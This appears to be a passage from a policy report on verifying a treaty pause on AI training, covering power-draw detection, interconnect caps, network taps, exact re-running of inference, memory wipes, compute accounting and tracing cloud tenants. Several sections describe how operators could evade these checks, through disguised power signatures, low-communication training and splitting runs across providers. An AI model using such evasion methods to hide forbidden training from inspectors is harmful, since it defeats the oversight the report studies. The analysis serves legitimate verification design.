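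Combining alarms from neighbouring chips has the same weakness. If 2,000 chips in a hall each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours at random, inspectors would see about four a minute. A forbidden run across the hall could set off all 2,000 within seconds, which would be easy to spot, but a software update that changed how every chip did its permitted work could do the same.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated readings from a single power meter on a whole data centre and measured how much it helps to watch for longer. Their detector looks for the regular cycle of training, even if the cycle's speed drifts. With a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute period, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training. The meter would need to take only two readings a second, so inspectors could fit one to an existing site.

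They then tested eight classes of disguise and a stronger variant of one of them. Most failed almost completely, but the strongest hid training in 73% of five-minute periods. To judge a whole day, Kimpson and colleagues gave each period a p-value, the share of training-free periods that looked at least as much like training. They turned this into a score:

score = 1 / (2 × √p)

A period with a p-value of 0.01 scores 5, while one with 0.5 scores about 0.7. The detector multiplies the scores as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. An honest site's scores average 1, so if the periods are independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1%, however long inspectors watch.

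This method caught 44% of the best-disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Each simulated run kept the same basic rhythm throughout, and some rhythms were much easier to hide than others, so the chances of detection in the day's 288 periods were not independent. If they had been, at 27% each, practically no run could have avoided detection for a full day. For 25 of the 200 runs, the scores did not grow on average, so this test would not have flagged them however long it continued.

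A run that escapes detection on the first day may therefore still be undetected after 180 days of monitoring. Inspectors would probably gain more from a different kind of evidence on such runs, such as traffic between chips, than from more weeks of the same measurements.

The disguise that worked best also wasted computation, the most useful resource a cheater has. When Kimpson and colleagues tried it on a small language model with 30 million parameters, training needed 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more after they tuned the training settings. With a 93% increase, the reference run would need about 31,000 H100e. Nobody has tested whether the increase is the same for large models.

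A site-wide meter also produces fewer false alarms, because inspectors run one test per site. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per site, 500 honest sites would produce an average of 0.5 false alarms. But the meter may miss a run that uses only a small part of a site. In most of the simulations, the main training run used 90% of the computing power, and Kimpson and colleagues did not test shares below 20%. Some operators may also install equipment that smooths their power draw to protect the grid. Inspectors would then need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

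### How much hidden work the energy bill can rule out

Inspectors could also use power readings for compute accounting, by adding up the energy that the declared work should have used and comparing the total with the meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work could still go unnoticed.

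If inspectors have only a meter and know the number format of the declared work, then in the worst case they could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the chip could do in that format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. This is an upper limit, and the hardware may not allow that much, but Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity in their own tests.

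The limit falls to 0.34 if inspectors can re-run the declared work on their own hardware and know how fast the operator's chips were running. No method of checking the chips' speed is ready for use. The limit falls to 0.059 with further assumptions about what the hidden work is and how much power the chip draws before it computes anything.

Even a limit of 0.059 is too loose to catch the reference run in the hypothetical country. If it applied to all 1 million H100e, hidden work equal to 59,000 chips at full speed could go undetected. The reference run, at 40% utilisation, equals about 6,500 chips at full speed. This comparison is rough because Kimpson and colleagues did not calculate a limit for whole data centres, but it suggests that energy readings alone can't provide the 2% accuracy assumed earlier. Inspectors would also need other records of what the chips did.

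### Permitted science and permitted training

Inspectors have to avoid mistaking permitted scientific simulations for training, and make sure that runs declared as simulations aren't forbidden training.

Existing tests cover only a narrow range of scientific computing. Of Rahman and Tajdari's 185 non-AI runs, 65 were scientific computing, such as simulations of many bodies moving under gravity, and the rest were mostly cryptocurrency mining, graphics and idle chips. Rahman and Tajdari did not test large data-processing jobs, which are common in real data centres. Gargiulo and Kulp's 25 kinds of non-AI work were mostly basic operations, such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices, rather than complete scientific programs.

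The best method depends on how varied the work is. A weather centre that runs the same few programs every day could give inspectors a reference recording of each, but this would be much harder at a university cluster where hundreds of researchers run their own code. Kimpson's monitor checks whether work matches the declaration, so it was correctly in alarm for 99.8% of the 57 minutes when the chip did undeclared non-AI work. At a university, it might never be silent. A detector that Kimpson had fitted to examples of training raised no alarms during the same period. Such a detector would suit a varied science cluster better, provided that inspectors first tested it on the programs people use there.

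A site-wide meter could flag some scientific computing as training, because it detects any strong cycle of about the right speed. Kimpson and colleagues warn that an ordinary program that repeats the same calculation could trigger it, as could inference on a large batch of stored questions. They suggest keeping a list of known harmless cycles for each site. An operator who knew the list could try to exploit it, so inspectors could not automatically ignore every listed cycle.

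To resolve an alarm, inspectors could re-run parts of the declared work and count only verified work in the compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. This should suit simulations that give the same answer every time. It is less conclusive when a program does more operations than its declared total. In training, for instance, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 FLOP might take 1.5 × 10^25.

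Permitted training is harder to handle than simulation, because a detector can't distinguish an approved run from a forbidden one. Adding permitted training to the reference recording would also be risky. When full training of a model made up 7% of the recordings used to fit Kimpson's detector, the detector no longer flagged a separate run of the same kind. Kimpson was studying sabotage, but an approved run that inspectors recorded in good faith could have the same effect. A treaty could avoid this by confining permitted training to designated clusters, where inspectors have access to the code. Any sign of training elsewhere would then be a reason to investigate.

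### From one chip to a real cluster

Nobody has yet shown that these methods work on a cluster large enough for the reference run. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip and models with up to 21 billion parameters. Kimpson also used one chip, with a model of only 168 million parameters. Rahman and Tajdari ran the largest tests, with up to eight chips in one machine and training runs on models of up to 70 billion parameters. The site-wide detector has been tested only on simulated data, and Kimpson and colleagues did not check their model of inference power against real measurements.

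Larger clusters may make training easier to detect. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several chips, even when the kind of disguise was new to it. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed a single A100's power draw by only about 0.4%, but they expect a much larger swing when many chips pause together. However, real clusters run many jobs at once, and their operators may have written special software to hide training, which none of these experiments tested.

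Putting a probe on every chip in the hypothetical country would mean installing a million devices, which inspectors would have to protect from tampering. Built-in readings need no new devices but require secure hardware that is not yet available. A power meter at each site would be far simpler to install and guard, but less likely to detect a run that uses a small share of the site.

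## Restricting and checking what inference clusters send

Chip readings can miss disguised training, and they don't distinguish an approved model's inference from a forbidden one's. Inspectors can get a different kind of evidence from the data that moves in and out of groups of chips and from the contents of the chips' memory. They can cap the traffic, record it, repeat some of the work that produced it, and have the memory cleared. To set an upper limit on how much computing could have been diverted, they also have to show that declared work accounts for nearly everything the chips could have done.

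### Interconnect limits

Interconnect limits work because training needs heavy traffic to share corrections to the model's parameters, and inference does not. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of corrections takes up 1.34 TB. A group of chips that sends and receives one set every ten seconds needs more than 260 GB/s. A group of 72 chips serving customers needs about 1.4 MB/s, if each chip handles 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second and each token takes two bytes. Sending a single set of corrections would take more than 15 days if the group's link were capped at 1 MB/s.

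Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version of this check, using two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. They trained two language models across both servers, then ran models that generate text, images and video.

| Work | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 1 GB/s in one comparison, 2 to 3 GB/s in others |
| Low-communication training | bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
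| Image generation | peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Text generation | about 10 kB/s on average |

A limit of 1 MB/s separated training from inference in every test, although image generation came close to it. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit, so inspectors would need to make an exception for that. They could, for example, check the model on their own server before letting it through.

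The low-communication run used DiLoCo, a published method in which the copies pool their results much less often, in this case every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the bursts still set off the alarm. A hard cap would flatten such bursts, so inspectors should also watch total volume. The prototype has a second alarm at 2 GB an hour, which a link running constantly at 1 MB/s would trip because it carries 3.6 GB an hour.

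These results are only weak evidence about real data centres. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, where the operator could falsify its reports. The cluster had only four chips, and the models were small. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, methods that train only a small fraction of a model's parameters, or scientific computing, which can legitimately involve heavy traffic.

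Rival governments would need a limiter that the operator can't reprogram. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering company Amodo Design has built a prototype that limits traffic for a single tray of chips. A cruder option is to replace the fast cables between racks, which carry about 400 GB/s, with ordinary ones that carry about 100 MB/s. Clymer judges in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* that governments could do either securely with a year's preparation. Inspectors could confirm by eye that the fast cables were gone.

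Negotiators would still have to agree on how high to set the cap. Clymer estimates from Google's published traffic that a rack of about 100 H100e receives an average of 20 kB/s of text, and he proposes a cap of 100 kB/s. This is a tenth of the prototype's limit and would block the prototype's image generation, so image services would need clusters with a looser cap.

Formatting could be a bigger problem than images. Chat services usually send each token as soon as the model produces it, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that formatting adds about 200 bytes per token. The 72-chip group would then send around 144 MB/s instead of 1.4 MB/s, so operators would have to add the formatting on machines outside the capped link.

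An interconnect limit also does not prevent training inside a single group. A rack of 100 H100e at 40% utilisation would reach the draft treaty's limit for further training, 10^23 FLOP, in 29 days, and its limit for new models, 10^24 FLOP, in 292 days. The reference run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same rack 80 years. Interconnect limits work much better against large runs than against the smallest runs the treaty forbids.

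Even against large runs, the check works only if training still needs far more communication than inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that better distributed training methods could change that. Clymer doubts that limits alone would slow reinforcement learning much, even with current methods.

### Network taps

An interconnect limit controls how much data moves but gives inspectors no information about its content. A network tap can record the content, but operators would hardly let a rival government read their customers' messages or copy their models. Cankaya and colleagues designed a tap for the cables between a data centre and the outside world that keeps the data private:

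1. The tap computes a hash of each small batch of traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes.
2. It sends the verifier the hashes and nothing else. A glass splitter on the cable gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that no other information is leaving.
3. The operator stores the original traffic.
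4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility.

If the data doesn't match its hash, the operator has altered or lost the record. The design doesn't need a chip that both governments trust, which would be very hard to make. Each side relies on its own electronics, and the shared parts, such as the splitters, are simple enough for both to inspect.

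Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the device in software, at about 39 megabits a second. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

The hashing itself is further along. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested whether one server with a 32-core processor could hash everything on a link carrying 400 gigabits a second. With the fastest hash functions, the server kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more but fell behind with packets of 512 bytes or less.

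Chat services tend to send small packets, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate at about 200 bytes. But by their figures, even a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity would send only about 640 gigabits of this traffic per second. An operator could spread that over enough links for the servers to keep up.

Choosing a hash function is harder. The functions that kept up with 1,500-byte packets use a secret key, and their hashes count as evidence only if the operator doesn't know it. But in Cankaya and colleagues' design, the operator recomputes every hash and so would need the key. BLAKE3, the only function tested that needs no key, kept up only with 9,000-byte packets. Custom hardware might remove this conflict, but Amodo Design has not yet tested it.

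A tap on the outside cables records what enters and leaves, which can make it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the building, but it can't show that no such work took place inside. Taps on the fast links between chips would capture training directly, but those links carry far more data. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open questions about these taps, including whether the light signal would need amplifying after a splitter divides it.

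All of this assumes that data can get in or out only through the tapped cables. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that the equipment to make this nearly true would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price. The estimate comes from three weeks of research and assumes a guarded site with unannounced inspections.

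### Re-running a sample of outputs

A tap records what crossed the cable, but not which model produced it. Inspectors can check the model by running the recorded inputs through the declared model on machines they trust and comparing its outputs with the recorded ones. This could expose some forbidden work that power readings would correctly classify as inference. For instance, if chips were running an undeclared model to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, the declared model would not reproduce those outputs.

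Rounding complicates the comparison. Chips keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. With three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Different chips and software add in different orders, and the small discrepancies sometimes change a word in the output.

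Inspectors could accept outputs that nearly match, but part of every output would then go unverified. Drawing on earlier work by Rinberg and others, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that part at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could send out 40 megabits of unverified data per second, enough to transfer a 1 TB model in under three days.

Exact matching would close this gap, and it now looks possible for inference. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that standard inference software on Nvidia chips gives identical results every time if five things stay the same:

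- the model of chip
- the AI model's exact parameters
- the way the work is divided among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests the chips process together at each step (the batch size)

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. The exceptions were some models with heavily compressed parameters, where the software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

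The inspectors don't need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how several Nvidia chips round numbers, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. In one test it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values he compared. The program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, the design behind most leading systems, though he expects that supporting them would require no new kinds of calculation.

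Inspectors would need to re-run only a small sample. If a share *p* of the operator's records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

By checking 3,200 requests, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are. Cankaya estimates that this check would take 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could do it in under three hours. Imitating the chips on ordinary processors is much slower and would take at least 30 processors running all day.

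Inspectors need the model to re-run any calculation, but the operator will want to keep it secret. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a sealed room inside the operator's data centre with three separate computer systems. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each system repeats the calculation, and a short verdict leaves the room only if all three agree. The room exists only as a design, and it may be harder to secure than the taps because even a few leaked bits could matter.

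Zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, might eventually make the room unnecessary. Cankaya's overview cites a system that takes 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 3,200 proofs a day would occupy about 30 A100s. But nobody has yet combined such proofs with exact rounding for a large model.

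Cheating could cause a mismatch, but so could a hardware fault or an error in the checking software. The two governments would need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, and Cankaya leaves this part of his system largely unspecified.

Permitted training is harder to re-run than inference. In the discussion below Cankaya's overview, one reader objected that exact repetition requires all the software to behave predictably, and that any update could break it. Cankaya replied that most inference software already behaves predictably. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones and unpredictable addition is more common. Cankaya's experiments covered only inference, although he notes that some leading developers already prefer predictable software for training.

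A more basic limit of re-running is that the sample comes from the operator's own records. If a chip does forbidden work and sends nothing out, there is no record of that work to check, so a larger sample won't help.

### Memory proofs and wipes

A forbidden model has to be stored in memory while it trains. Inspectors can test for this without searching the memory by making the operator fill it with other data. They send a short random key, which the machine uses to generate enough data to occupy every free location. They then request the contents of random locations and allow very little time for each answer. A machine that answers correctly and promptly must have stored the data, which leaves no room for anything else.

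The time limit has to be too short for the machine to recalculate a missing value on demand. In the tests for Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, the main processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in the one millisecond allowed. The engineers arranged the data so that recovering a missing value would take at least 65,536 hashes.

Inspectors can use this procedure in two ways. In a wipe, the random data replaces everything, and the operator then reloads an approved model. In a memory proof, the approved model stays and the random data fills the remaining space. Since training generally needs more memory than inference with the same model, filling the memory could make training impossible. However, a chip's memory use varies with incoming requests, and Cankaya lists finding a method that allows nearly normal service as an open problem.

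Clymer sets a demanding standard for wipes. He considers a 1 GB model hidden on a rack of 100 chips with 192 GB of memory each. The model would take up about 0.005% of the memory, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.99% of it. By the sampling formula, about 58,000 random questions would give a 95% chance of hitting a gap that small. At one millisecond per question, inspectors could ask them all in about a minute. The verifier would need longer to calculate the right answers but could do that in advance.

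Wiping every part of the memory is harder. The operating system and drivers need some space, and devices such as network switches have their own memory. Amodo Design expects to reduce the part it can't wipe to less than 1 GiB, about the size of the hidden model in Clymer's example. If that figure applies to each tray, a whole rack would still not meet his standard.

Wipes are also slow. Based on tests with Nvidia H200 chips, Amodo Design estimates that wiping one tray of the newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks and more than 24 hours with them. The disks would take this long because the test drive slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed once its fast cache was full. The engineers plan to study writing to several disks in parallel, wiping in stages, and keeping storage outside the trays.

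Clymer wants wipes every few minutes, which these times rule out. Less frequent wipes could still help if the cluster also has an interconnect limit, because the operator would have to resend a forbidden model after each wipe. At 100 kB/s, a 3 GB model takes more than eight hours to arrive. A 43-minute wipe every eight hours would take up about 9% of the cluster's working time, and a daily one would take up 3%. These figures leave out the disks, so they apply only if the operator removes the disks or inspectors can control them some other way.

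Both uses depend on the verifier knowing how much memory each machine has and on no machine being able to fetch its answers from another. Inspectors would therefore need to open some machines to look for undeclared parts, and to test connected machines simultaneously.

### Compute accounting and the 95% target

Compute accounting deals with the work that leaves no record. Inspectors estimate how much chip time the verified work needed and compare it with the time available:

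unexplained share = 1 − (chip-hours needed for verified work / chip-hours available)

Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100e runs for a day, which provides 240,000 chip-hours. Its operator declares 400 million requests, and inspectors re-run a sample and find that each takes two chip-seconds on average. The declared work then needed about 222,000 chip-hours, or 93% of the total. If these estimates are right, the operator could have diverted at most the remaining 7%, which is equivalent to about 740 chips running all day.

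Clymer argues that inspectors should account for more than 95% of a cluster's computing. He chose this figure because he thinks a country might keep about 5% of its computing in undeclared sites anyway, so diverting less than that would add little. As alternatives, he suggests wiping memory every few minutes or re-running outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry unverified data. He thinks either would also slow training considerably. When he wrote the essay, he knew of no prototype that met any of the three targets and left open whether they were feasible. In a later note, he says he now thinks developers could build these checks at short notice, and that memory proofs and output re-running in particular will probably work.

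Since then, Cankaya has shown exact re-running on a small model. The wipes Amodo Design tested are still far slower than Clymer's target. Cankaya writes in his overview that a study of "computational accounting" will be published soon. Neither he nor Clymer reports a test in which inspectors explained 95% of a working cluster.

The target is also less strict than it sounds. The table applies it to the hypothetical country and shows how long the unexplained chips would take to complete the reference run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

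| H100e running | Share explained | H100e unexplained | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 50,000 | 59 days |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 10,000 | 293 days |
| 100,000 | 95% | 5,000 | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 | 99% | 1,000 | 8 years |

With a million chips running, inspectors who met the target of explaining 95% of the computing could still miss three reference runs at once. They would have to explain about 98.4% to rule out even one run that finished in 180 days. If the number of running chips were cut by 90%, explaining 95% would be enough.

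A sample of re-run requests large enough to catch false records easily may still be too small to account for chip time. Suppose, for illustration, that the chip time per request varies by about as much as its average. With 3,200 re-run requests, the estimated average would have a margin of error of about 3.5%, which is larger than the whole reference run's share. Reducing the margin to 1% would take about 40,000 requests.

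A larger sample won't correct a consistent error. If the operator's chips worked faster than the inspectors' test assumed, the declared work took less time than it appeared to, leaving more time for other work. Exact re-running helps because rounding depends on the software and often on the batch size, which largely determine how fast the chips work. However, Cankaya found that some changes in batch size leave the output unchanged.

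Idle time is a problem even when the operator is honest. Demand for AI services falls at night, and the formula counts an idle chip as unexplained. A cluster that is busy 70% of the time could not pass a 95% test on its requests alone. The operator could switch off spare chips under supervision or fill their memory with the verifier's random data. Power readings could help confirm that a chip was idle.

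Inspectors would gain most by accounting for each rack separately and combining this with an interconnect limit. If 5% of a whole cluster is unexplained, that 5% could consist of entire racks. If inspectors can instead explain 95% of each rack, a rack of 100 H100e has at most five unexplained, and the interconnect limit prevents those five from working closely with chips elsewhere. Five H100e would take 1.6 years to reach 10^23 FLOP and 16 years to reach 10^24.

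Reinforcement learning is again the exception, because chips can generate attempts without exchanging much data. The spare capacity of many racks could add up, so the countrywide figure of 50,000 unexplained H100e still applies. Inspectors would have to rely on taps and exact re-running to stop the results from leaving the racks.

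## Finding out who really rents the computing power

Interconnect limits, taps and compute accounting are aimed at violations by a cluster's operator. But operators often rent out their chips, and the company that breaks a pause may be a customer that isn't listed in the hardware register. To find that company, inspectors need to know who rents the chips, who controls each customer and what else that customer rents.

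### Tenants, providers and landlords

A cloud provider controls the building, the machines and the software that divides them among customers, while a tenant controls only the programs it runs. A tenant can therefore disguise training but can't alter the chips' power and memory readings, so Rahman and Tajdari treat the two as separate threats. If the provider is honest, inspectors can trust the readings even if the chips aren't tamper-proof.

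Many data centres also have a landlord who leases racks to several companies, an arrangement called colocation. The tenants share the building's electricity, cooling and network connections. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) write that colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, and that landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are. For an inspector's purposes, a company that keeps its own servers in a leased rack is an operator, because it controls the hardware.

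The name on the contract may not be the real customer's. A company can rent through a subsidiary or a front company in another country, and the provider may know only the company that signed.

### What Chinese companies rent abroad

The best evidence on the size of this market concerns Chinese AI companies, which US export rules bar from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in South-East Asian data centres. It also cites reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was deploying about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a provider called Aolani Cloud. At roughly 2.5 H100e per B200, that is 90,000 H100e, enough to do the reference run of 10^26 FLOP in about 32 days. A White House adviser said that a third Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had used high-end Nvidia chips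 in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

Most of this was legal. The US Commerce Department concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). However, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs the department's export controls, confirms that suppliers already needed a licence to provide advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. So a Chinese company could freely rent a chip in Malaysia that it could not freely buy there. Because renting broke no rule, these deals show how large and opaque the market is, but they are weak evidence of how well a cheater could hide in it.

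ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1,026,000 H100e remotely, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than a third of the 2.8 million H100e it estimates are available to China in total. The author assigned a range of possible sizes to each known project, such as a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Malaysia, and added a multiplier for undiscovered projects. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew values from these ranges about 200,000 times and tallied the totals.

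The result depends heavily on the author's assumptions, especially the multiplier. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would say. A separate demand-based estimate also came to about 2.8 million H100e, which supports the total but not the rented share. The gap between the low and high figures for rented computing is 1.2 million H100e, enough for 74 reference runs at once.

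ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably can't use these chips for large training runs, because of delays on the connection to China. A reader replied that delay doesn't prevent training and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad probably matter more. The reader has the better argument, since the heavy traffic during training is between chips in the same building. The reports about Alibaba and ByteDance also suggest that such training already happens.

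### Customer identity and ownership

Cloud providers already collect their customers' names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses and login times, according to Seferis and Fist's *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026). In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify who was using their servers to train AI, much as banks verify their customers. Shah and Feldman describe that proposal as effectively dead.

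Checking ownership is harder. *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), citing a Financial Times investigation, reports that Nvidia asks large buyers for at least three years of company records and evidence that most of their executives and owners are not Chinese nationals. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider with links to a Chinese games company, still became a major buyer. In the year from December 2024, its Malaysian affiliate imported equipment declared at $4.6 billion. At $500,000 for 16 H100s, that sum would buy about 147,000 H100e, enough for nine reference runs. The Financial Times concluded that overseas companies in the chain had made it hard to identify the real buyers and users.

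A company's address is even less informative. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that both companies had Chinese owners. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026), the two companies leased or sold some of the chips to companies in South-East Asia, and the US government has accused neither California company of wrongdoing.

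Export controls restrict customers by nationality, whereas a pause would forbid the training itself, whoever did it. Inspectors would therefore need ownership records to identify which customers belong to the same group, so that they could add up the computing each group uses.

Grouping chips by customer would also make chip readings more useful. In a random sample from a whole country, false flags can outnumber true ones. Suppose instead that inspectors test 20 of the 16,200 chips that one customer rents. At the lowest detection rate, 43%, they could expect eight or nine flags if the customer is training and fewer than one if it isn't. The advantage shrinks if the customer rents through dozens of companies that seem unrelated, because each company's group of chips is then small and resembles those of many honest customers.

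### The payment trail

Payments can reveal links between companies that have no common owner on paper. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips to China through a front company. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, companies in Hong Kong and mainland China allegedly paid for the shipments, although the paperwork named other end users. The case concerns chip purchases, but a provider that rents out computing power could also check whether someone other than the customer is paying, and ask why.

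How conspicuous the payments are depends on the size of the run. The table assumes an illustrative rental price of $2 per H100e per hour and 40% utilisation.

| Forbidden run | H100e for 180 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (draft treaty's limit for further training) | 16 | $140,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP (draft treaty's limit for new models) | 160 | $1.4 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (reference run) | 16,200 | $140 million |

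A new company with no obvious income would attract attention if it spent $140 million on computing, but at $140,000 it would look like any other start-up. Parent companies also pay their subsidiaries' bills for ordinary reasons, so an unexpected payer proves nothing alone, but it is a reason to look at what the customer is running.

### The pattern of use

Seferis and Fist propose that providers sort jobs by three measurements: total computing, computing per second, and traffic between machines. Providers would classify a job as training if it exceeds the limits on all three measurements or if the customer declares it as training. They would classify any other job that exceeds one or two limits as potential training. Because a cheater might divide a run into many jobs, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit for a single job at 10^24 FLOP when the law applies from 10^26 FLOP.

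They are right that a disguise can't reduce the total computing that training needs, and exceeding the limit on total computing is enough to put a job on the list. But they also argue that a disguise can only add activity to a job and can't reduce the speed or traffic that training needs. This is too strong, because low-communication training greatly reduces traffic and a patient cheater can train more slowly.

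The bigger problem is that many permitted jobs would also be on the list. A company serving a chatbot on 1,000 H100e at 40% utilisation passes 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections because so few companies can afford to train a leading model. That reasoning doesn't suit the draft treaty, which bans new training runs of 10^24 FLOP or more. Keeping the same hundredfold margin would mean a limit of 10^22 FLOP per job, which ten H100e reach in about a month. Providers would need chip readings to distinguish training from the many permitted services listed.

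### Pooling records across providers

Seferis and Fist call the splitting of a run "compute structuring", after the practice of dividing bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit. A developer might train for a while with one provider and continue with another, or use several at once. To detect this, they would have providers send records of large jobs to a central body, with an identifier in place of each customer's name. For each customer, the central body would then:

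1. collect every job that counts as training or potential training
2. add together jobs that ran one after another, since each might have continued the last
3. add together jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a large amount of data
4. flag the customer for inspection if the combined computing, or computing per second, exceeds a limit.

The aim is to make secret training too slow to be worthwhile. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish within 18 months, and they set the limit on speed so that a run kept below it would take at least three years. For 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, the limit is about 2,700 H100e. If a customer splits the reference run equally among ten providers, each supplies 1,620 H100e, which is below the limit, but the pooled records add up to six times the limit.

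The argument depends on whether each provider can recognise possible training on its own machines. Rahman and Tajdari warn that the defence against splitting fails if tenants can disguise their training. In the ten-provider example, flags from any two providers would exceed the limit. Even if each provider had only a 43% chance of detecting the training, there would be a 97% chance that at least two would flag it, provided their errors were independent. But if one provider missed the training, others probably would too, as happens with detection on individual chips.

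The central body also has to recognise the ten tenants as one customer, so pooling depends on good ownership checks. If the tenants rent through ten companies with no visible connection, the body will have ten separate identifiers and no reason to add their usage together, unless it also compares traffic between different customers.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails outright for a training run whose parts train almost independently and exchange very little data. When they wrote, researchers had reduced traffic about 500-fold, but only for models of up to 1 billion parameters on four servers with eight chips each. Seferis and Fist thought even a thousandfold reduction would leave a leading model's traffic easy to detect. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* treats the threat as more serious and warns that recent advances could let developers train leading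 models on scattered hardware.

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host the training of a leading model, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that concentrated ownership makes monitoring fairly easy. This may hold for the largest runs, but any provider with 1,000 H100e to rent could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month. Small providers can also grow quickly, so a pool limited to today's ten largest could miss a provider that becomes large later. Aolani reportedly had about $100 million of hardware before its ByteDance deal, which was worth more than $2.5 billion.

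### A duty to report, and the US rule of November 2026

Providers have little commercial reason to report a good customer, so governments have to require reporting. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends that authorities also monitor rentals below the reporting threshold for signs that a customer is splitting a large rental into smaller ones. It also notes that governments can tighten restrictions on digital access quickly. A provider can cut off a suspicious tenant at once, but a seller can't easily recall a chip.

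The closest existing model is a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to about 760 H100 chips. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked closely enough to work as one.

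A data centre that starts providing such customers with computing above the threshold after the sale also needs a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them, and officials decide on applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

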